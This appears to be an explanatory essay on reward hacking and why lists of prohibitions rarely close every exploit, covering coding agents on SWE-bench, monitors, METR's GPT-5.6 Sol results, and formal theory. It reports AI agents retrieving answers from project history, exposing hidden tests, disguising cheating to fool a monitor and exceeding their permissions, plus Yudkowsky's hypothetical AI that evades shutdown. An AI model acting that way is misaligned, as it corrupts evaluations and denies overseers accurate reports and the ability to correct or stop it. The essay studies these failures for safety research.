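### How much the leaks were worth

Cursor measured the effect of closing both main routes at once. Its stricter harness deletes the project's history before the agent starts and restores it for scoring. It also blocks network access except to whitelisted package registries.

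On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor has an interest in the result, because it sells coding tools and prefers its own private benchmark to the public ones. But its own model's score dropped the most, which makes the figures more credible.

Cursor also had a language model examine 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max on the standard harness. It classified 63 percent of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. Those runs account for about 55 of the model's 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points on the stricter harness. If sealing the answers affected only those runs, Opus could solve about three-quarters of the problems in them without looking up the answer.

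The agent could still download the fix if the whitelisted registries hold later releases of the project it is repairing. To prevent this, the harness would have to restrict versions as well as websites. Jain calls the network control a best effort.

One experiment found no benefit from the leak. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained an agent in an environment that intercepted attempts to retrieve the fix and returned a warning. When the researchers later lifted the restriction, the agent's score fell slightly. They think it had never learned to use the exploit well, so its attempts were less successful than ordinary work. If they are right, a patch during training can keep the optimiser from becoming skilled at the exploit, as well as making one score accurate, although the result covers only one agent.

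### Searching for an answer that is gone

A program can also keep trying an exploit after a patch removes its benefit. Gui gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system, and tried to remove every trace of the answers. The environment had no network access or future commits, and the agents could read files but not change them. Each model tried every task three times.

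Nearly every model still looked for the answer. The agents usually began with honest work and turned to the project's history when they got stuck. Some then searched Git's internal storage for deleted commits or looked through the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source code.

Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers, and the *SWE-Master* result fits that explanation. Gui's experiment included models from several developers but did not compare training with and without leaked answers, so it doesn't test the explanation. The count may also include some honest work, because it covers commands that list installed packages and header files. Several of the 20 tasks were about missing headers or package dependencies, and a programmer would have good reason to run those commands on them.

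Gui found more attempts on harder tasks, whereas *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating on tasks that were originally easier. The two results may be compatible. In Gui's experiment an honest solution exists, and an agent that finds it quickly has no reason to search for the answer. In *ImpossibleBench* no honest solution can pass, so an easy task mainly helps the agent understand the code well enough to cheat.

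The Qwen Team found that agents can keep attempting an exploit after it stops raising their score. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later paper by the team, examined a model's training runs after future commits were removed. The agent still searched the project's history in 21 percent of runs. It passed the tests in 57 percent of those, compared with 60 percent of all runs. In the 4 percent of runs where it retrieved a ready-made solution, it passed 72 percent of the time. Removing the commits seems to have worked, but the agent could apparently still raise its score by another route. These are only correlations, and agents may search the history mostly on tasks they would have failed anyway.

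### A list of forbidden behaviour that grows during training

The Qwen Team next patched the scorer. A monitor recorded each agent's commands, network use and file changes, compared them with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduced the reward for any match. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read a sample of new runs and looked for exploits that weren't on the list. The team added the recurring ones to the list and continued training.

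This is a blacklist with many rounds, and the team compared it with training without the monitor. The figures are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and the last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no match with the list | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with a match | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The ordinary score fell by almost 8 points while the share of apparently honest solutions rose by 20 points, so anyone comparing the models by ordinary score alone would have preferred the one that cheated more.

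This result may be only apparent, because the same monitor supplied the penalty and the count. An agent that switched to an exploit missing from the list would have received full reward, and its solution would have appeared in the table as honest. Monitors that are language models also miss cheating that they are meant to detect. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught only 42 to 65 percent of it on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent described its cheating as a way to support older versions of the software, and the monitor accepted this.

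The low match rate shows that agents learned to avoid the patterns on the list. To tell whether the patches were starting to converge, we would need to know how many new patterns the reviewer found in each round. If that number fell towards zero while the reviewer kept looking just as hard, it would be evidence that few exploits remained that the agent could find. The team doesn't expect this to happen, and argues that no fixed scorer can stay effective as models improve.

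### Permission in place of prohibition

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in a November 2025 study that models that learned to exploit their scorers in training also behaved worse in other ways. According to Rogero's summary, they became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the problem from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic also tried an approach that doesn't forbid the exploit.

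Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. When a model is rewarded for an exploit that its prompt forbids, training reinforces disobedience as well as the exploit. With permission, the model gets the same reward while following its instructions, so training does less to teach it to ignore people, a habit that could affect tasks that have nothing to do with tests.

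For the vacuum robot, this would mean telling it that it may empty its bag on the carpet for now. The flat would still be dirty, but the robot would not learn to ignore its owner. Developers who also want programs that work therefore still have to fix the scorer. Giving permission does let them see where the scorer is weak, and it may limit the damage from exploits they haven't found yet.

According to Rogero, nobody understands well why the method works, and later research has found gaps in it. Anthropic recommends it as one of several defences.

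### When the score depends on the treatment of cheating

By June 2026, cheating had made one of the best-known measures of AI progress almost impossible to interpret. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, counting cheating as success raised it to more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its test.

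METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol used intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considers none of the estimates reliable.

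Counting every detected cheat as a failure gives the model no credit for problems it could have solved honestly, and Cursor's results suggest there can be many of these. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with problems it may be unable to solve. The true figure probably lies between the two results, but even 11.3 hours could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

METR also called the detection and reporting of such open misbehaviour a good sign about some of OpenAI's safety practices, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR discloses that its post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publication.

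According to Rogero, the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models, while *ImpossibleBench* found the same except for Claude models. On another benchmark, stronger models cheated less. How much a model cheats also depends heavily on the task. Opus 4.6 gained less than one point from the leaks in Cursor's comparison, but METR found that it tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of another set of programming tasks.

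The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents again went beyond what they were permitted to do, days after the company had tightened its controls in response to earlier breaches.

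## When can a list of prohibitions become complete?

The Qwen Team kept adding to its list of forbidden behaviour during training and did not expect to finish it. Sims and others stopped after a few patches and got the creatures they wanted. Some researchers have used thought experiments and proofs to try to explain in general terms when a list of bans can succeed.

The case against blacklists depends on a rich search space, many exploits that outscore the intended solution, and a score that keeps rewarding whatever made the forbidden solution attractive. If the vacuum robot's owner scored it by the dirt left on the floor at the end instead of the dirt it takes in, the robot would gain nothing by emptying its bag anywhere in the flat.

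A ban is often harder to specify than it looks. "Poisonous" is one word, but according to Arbital, the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is very complicated. An instruction to avoid "strange solutions that nobody wants" has the same problem. People understand it because they know roughly what other people want, but a program would need that knowledge spelled out.

### Patch resistance

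In his entry *patch resistant*, Yudkowsky calls a problem patch resistant if most simple solutions would only make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still have a solution. He gives two main reasons why a problem might be patch resistant.

One reason a list of prohibitions can stay incomplete is that some actions are useful for almost any goal. An AI can usually achieve more if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers write a shutdown function and the AI deletes it. They add a penalty of a million points for deleting or blocking the function, and the AI writes another function that restarts it after a shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, and the AI builds a separate agent to continue its work while it is technically off. After each penalty, the AI still scores better if its work continues.

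The other reason is that a full description of the desired behaviour may be very long. Suppose the programmers want to make people happy and reward smiles. The AI proposes to hold people's lips in a smile with metal pins. The programmers switch the goal to the brain states that normally produce smiles, and the AI moves on to heroin and then to the brain's own opiates, as in the happiness example. Replacing the goal instead of only adding bans does not necessarily help, because if the new goal is also too simple, its highest-scoring solution may be just as bad.

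Yudkowsky compares this to an old problem in AI research. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which could also have set it off. Researchers using formal logic needed more and more special rules for such exceptions. Causal models made most of these rules unnecessary by representing the burglar and the earthquake as two possible causes of the alarm. Yudkowsky hopes that alignment researchers can also find a better way to represent their problem, so that they no longer need patch after patch.

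### Counting the rounds

A simple model shows how the width of patches and their side effects determine the number of rounds. Suppose *N* exploits outscore the intended solution, and each patch removes *m* of them but adds *a* new ones. The total falls by *m* − *a* in each round, so patching takes about

*N* / (*m* − *a*)

rounds if *m* is larger than *a*. Otherwise it never ends. The table shows the number of remaining exploits in two invented projects.

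| Patches so far | Project A: each patch removes 5, adds 2 | Project B: each patch removes 1, adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 12 |
| 1 | 57 | 13 |
| 5 | 45 | 17 |
| 10 | 30 | 22 |
| 20 | 0 | 32 |

Project B starts with a fifth as many exploits but ends with more than it started with. Lenat said, without giving a count, that the 1982 rule changes to the fleet game introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. If he was right, the game was in the same position as project B.

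The formula underestimates how many rounds project A takes. If every patch added exactly two exploits, the last one would too, so some exploits would always remain. Patching ends only when a patch removes all the remaining exploits and adds none. If the number of new exploits varies randomly around an average of two (a Poisson distribution), about one patch in seven adds none, and the project takes about 26 rounds on average instead of 20.

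The model leaves out several other things. Designers rarely know *N*, and it grows if a stronger optimiser can reach more of the search space. They may overlook an exploit and stop patching too early. Patches can also remove good solutions, as the over-strict repairs to KernelBench did. The model also treats all exploits alike, although a patch that leaves only a small advantage for cheating is much more useful than one that leaves a large advantage.

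*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports a 2026 experiment that followed repeated patching for longer than most, extending runs in five simulated rule systems from 10 to 100 iterations. The models kept finding loopholes until the end, although scores in most of the systems peaked early. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism. In the systems for drug patents and credit cards, later exploits worked the same way as earlier ones but complied with the wording of the patches.

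Such patches have a small *m* in the counting model. But the experiment counted all the loopholes found so far, a total that cannot fall, so the count doesn't show whether the number still open was growing or shrinking.

### A procedure that always finishes

Game theorists have a procedure that resembles repeated patching and always ends. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) describes it for a robot that has to cross a building without being seen. An opponent has placed sensors in the building that the robot cannot detect.

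The procedure, called the double oracle algorithm, starts with two lists, one containing a single path and the other a single sensor placement. It works out the best strategy for each side using only these lists. Once the lists are longer, this is usually a random mixture, such as one path 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. The algorithm then searches all possible paths for the best reply to the current sensor mixture, and all possible placements for the best reply to the current path mixture. It adds both replies to the lists and repeats the calculation. When neither search finds anything new, the two mixtures are the best possible strategies.

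This must happen eventually because the numbers of paths and placements are finite, but the lists may have to include every one of them first. The lists stayed short in tests by McMahan and colleagues, which took between 14 and 47 rounds. The 47-round test had 328 possible sensor placements.

The algorithm also gives upper and lower limits on the result the best strategies would achieve. When the limits are close together, neither side can gain much from a strategy that is not yet on its list, so it is safe to stop early. Designers who patch a scorer seldom have such a measure. They would need a search that always finds the best remaining exploit, but the training of KataGo's adversaries, for example, sometimes produced only a mediocre attack. The rules of the algorithm's game also stay the same, so no round creates new loopholes.

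Even under these conditions, the list can become impractically long. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which two players each choose a whole number up to some limit. The larger number earns one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. A person who reads these rules can see at once that the highest number is the best choice, but the algorithm reaches it slowly. If the highest number on the opponent's list is 7, the best reply is at most 8, because 8 earns double against 7 and no higher number does. The lists therefore grow one step at a time. With 20-digit binary numbers, there are about a million possibilities, and the algorithm takes hundreds of thousands of rounds from a random start.

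Another of their examples shows that an incomplete list can be good enough. One player chooses a secret string of 20 zeros and ones, and the other tries to guess it. A perfect strategy has to include all of the million or so strings. But if the first player picks at random from a list of only 100, no guess succeeds more than 1 percent of the time. Zhang and Sandholm note that the algorithm usually works well in practice, with tens or hundreds of rounds even in very large games.

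### Rewards that nobody can hack

The double oracle algorithm finds the best way to play when the score is correct, but a designer who patches a reward may be working with a score that is wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a flawed reward is safe to optimise. It compares a *proxy*, the reward that the agent receives, with the true reward, which measures what the designers want. The proxy is *hackable* if one *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

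In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point to the owner for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never increase its proxy reward by switching to a set of rooms with a lower true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two.

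The first proxy is safe only because each policy either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose a policy can also clean a room with some probability. One policy always cleans only the attic. Another cleans the attic 90 percent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the average proxy reward from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the average true reward from 1.9 to 1, so the proxy is hackable.

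Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. This holds even among policies that come close to the highest proxy reward. A list of penalties therefore makes a reward unhackable in this sense only if the final reward ranks every policy correctly.

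For a finite set of policies, they concluded that some incomplete proxy is always unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result, which fails in very simple cases. If there are only two policies and the designers prefer one, a proxy that ranks them correctly is the same as the true ranking, one that ranks them wrongly is hackable, and one that ranks them equally is useless. The corrected version requires policies that do not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. The paper also extends the theory to agents that exploit errors in a model of their environment, which is closer to the problem of a flawed simulator. For such agents, it gives a similar impossibility result but no guarantee for finite sets.

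Despite these results, patching can succeed if it gets the top of the ranking right. Unhackability requires the whole ranking to be right, so a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if both policies are poor and no search would choose either. In the example with probabilities, the robot still earns the most proxy reward by cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which gives the owner two points out of three. He would like the kitchen done too, but the robot has no reason to do any damage.

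Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. They cite earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues advise restricting the set of policies or limiting how hard the agent optimises.

### Something valuable left out

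*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose reward includes only some of the things a person values. All of these things compete for limited resources. The robot gains nothing by protecting the ones its reward omits, so if it settles on a final state, it will have reduced them to the lowest possible level.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of these four quantities, and resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that none of the four can fall below zero.

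| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system improves at first, because revenue and engagement start so low that raising them is worth losing a little diversity. Someone who tested the system at this stage would have approved it. After the midpoint, every further gain in reward makes the overall result worse.

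Adding diversity to the reward helps, raising the final value to 17.3, but the patch is incomplete because well-being still falls to zero. The loss can be much larger if well-being can fall far below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the loss has no limit, whichever things the designers leave out of the reward.

They also prove that regular changes to the reward can help. At each update, the person names the things that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at first. Once all four values reach 5, they matter equally, and the person can switch the system off with an overall value of 20. This is the best possible result, even though the reward never includes more than two of the four.

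This guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly between updates, not interfere with the updates, and not waste resources. A wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The person must also know what matters and notice when it is becoming scarce, which designers can't do if they have never thought of the exploit.

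### Listing what is allowed

Computer security specialists have argued about blacklists and whitelists for decades. Marcus Ranum, who wrote firewall software in the 1990s, made a well-known case for whitelists in his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. He calls blacklisting "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus program then recognised about 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. A list of those programs would have been much shorter, and it would also have blocked viruses that nobody had written yet.

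Ranum advised a bank that wanted to divert known attacks away from its website. He persuaded it to list the correct forms of web address instead and divert everything else, and he reports that the site held up well. He also argues that if finding and fixing holes one at a time worked, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of two or three a month. He contrasts the browser with mail programs such as Postfix, which had very few bugs and were designed as separate parts with limited permissions.

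Managers often told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list every legitimate program. He replied that a chief technology officer ought to know roughly what the company's technology is doing. That answer is reasonable for an office network but works less well for an optimiser. People run a search because they don't know the best solution, and a whitelist would exclude every good solution they had not foreseen. A list of conventional fleets would have kept Eurisko's exploits out of the tournament, along with the runner-up's fleet and any other new idea.

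Designers can instead list permitted materials or actions and let the optimiser combine them. Kevin's developers accepted only CUDA code, and Cursor allowed access only to certain package registries. The combinations can still contain exploits. Eurisko's ships, for example, used only equipment from the rule book, which was already a kind of whitelist. With ten permitted actions, there are 10<sup>20</sup> different sequences of 20 steps, too many to check.

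Arbital recommends that an AI work only within conservative categories of strategies that people have actively approved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead consider restricting the AI's effects. If their robot must leave everything outside its reward unchanged, and the reward correctly values what it does include, every gain in reward is a real gain. Combined with regular updates, this restriction leads to the best possible outcome in their model. The restriction needs no list of forbidden actions, but the robot has to recognise when it is affecting something nobody has named, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be difficult in practice.

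### Learning what the bans have in common

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, suggested having a system learn from its patches as examples. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, he imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong would like the robot to infer from these bans that it shouldn't break any vases. More ambitiously, he asks whether a system could learn from bans on breaking vases, vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings that it also shouldn't imprison small children.

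A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that neural networks might do this naturally, because they tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another commenter objected that the simplest rule is sometimes wrong. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "make them press the button" fits the examples and is simpler than any description of what they want. Someone who appears to be Armstrong later accepted the criticism and said that the post was old and he no longer really agreed with it, but didn't explain which parts he rejected.

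Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested a related method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. It trains an agent on the designers' reward, then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one already in use, by asking a person which example in each pair is better. A neural network learns a correction from these answers, the method adds it to the original reward, and the agent trains again. When an answer contradicts the original reward, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour, because most known exploits come from rewards that are too high in some situations.

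The correction is in effect a patch that the system learns from examples, and it can cover similar behaviour that nobody has labelled. On a set of reward-hacking problems, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero for one version of the method, a rare result showing that repeated repair can converge.

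The proof covers simple environments where the true reward depends in a known way on a known set of features. The designers must therefore already have listed everything that matters, even if they don't know how much each thing matters. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers would have to know that well-being counts. In the experiments, a formula based on the true reward produced the comparisons, with some random errors. Real people might not recognise a clever exploit, and the correction would then learn to reward it.

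Learning from patches can fail. Training KataGo on examples of cyclic attacks did not protect it from slightly different ones. A learned rule can be accurate on most cases and still fail against an optimiser that searches for exceptions. If the rule recognises 99 percent of 10,000 possible exploits, the other 100 remain available, and the optimiser will tend to settle on one of them because those still earn a high score.

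### Patches written by people who know the system

Another commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that anyone would write such narrow bans. The commenter argued that a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break other things. The commenter added that people who maintain a system know it well enough to write a fairly general patch or repair the underlying model. Someone pointed out in reply that the vase rules were only meant to illustrate the problem.

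This objection has some force, because Ofria's last repair in Avida covered every way of replicating faster, including ways he had never seen. But a general patch requires the designers to understand why the exploit works, and it can have side effects, as Krčah's second jumping score did. Designers can also know a system's rules very well without knowing all the ways to use them, as was true of the organisers of the fleet tournament.

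A recent example combines general patches with continued checking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that trained a coding model and graded its work in a separate environment, so the model could not tamper with the tests by changing the environment it worked in. The team also removed later versions of each project, which might have revealed the answers. Even so, a second model examined every solution that passed and gave no reward if it found a successful hack. The report doesn't include how many hacks the second model found, so we can't tell how much the general patches had missed.

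A list of prohibitions seems most likely to become complete in a narrow simulator. The designers control all the code and can restart the search as often as they like, and the number of possible exploits may be small. Sims and NERO's developers fixed their simulators well enough to get the behaviour they wanted.

But a simulator that seems fixed may be safe only from the search that tested it. Suppose one design in a million triggers a remaining error and the search samples designs at random. A run that tests 24,000 creatures, like one of Sims's, has about a 2 percent chance of finding the error, and a hundred such runs have a 91 percent chance. An evolutionary search could find it much sooner if partial versions of the exploit also score well. Yudkowsky's concern about patch resistance is similar. If developers have to keep patching an AI until it works, he expects it will probably fail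 again when it becomes more capable.

In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely accepted the argument but treated it as a reason to reject the whole design. He thought it unlikely that people would build systems that maximise a goal and rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because the approach looked "totally doomed". The Qwen Team has since trained a model in much this way, but for programming tasks, while Christiano was writing about how to align AI systems in general.
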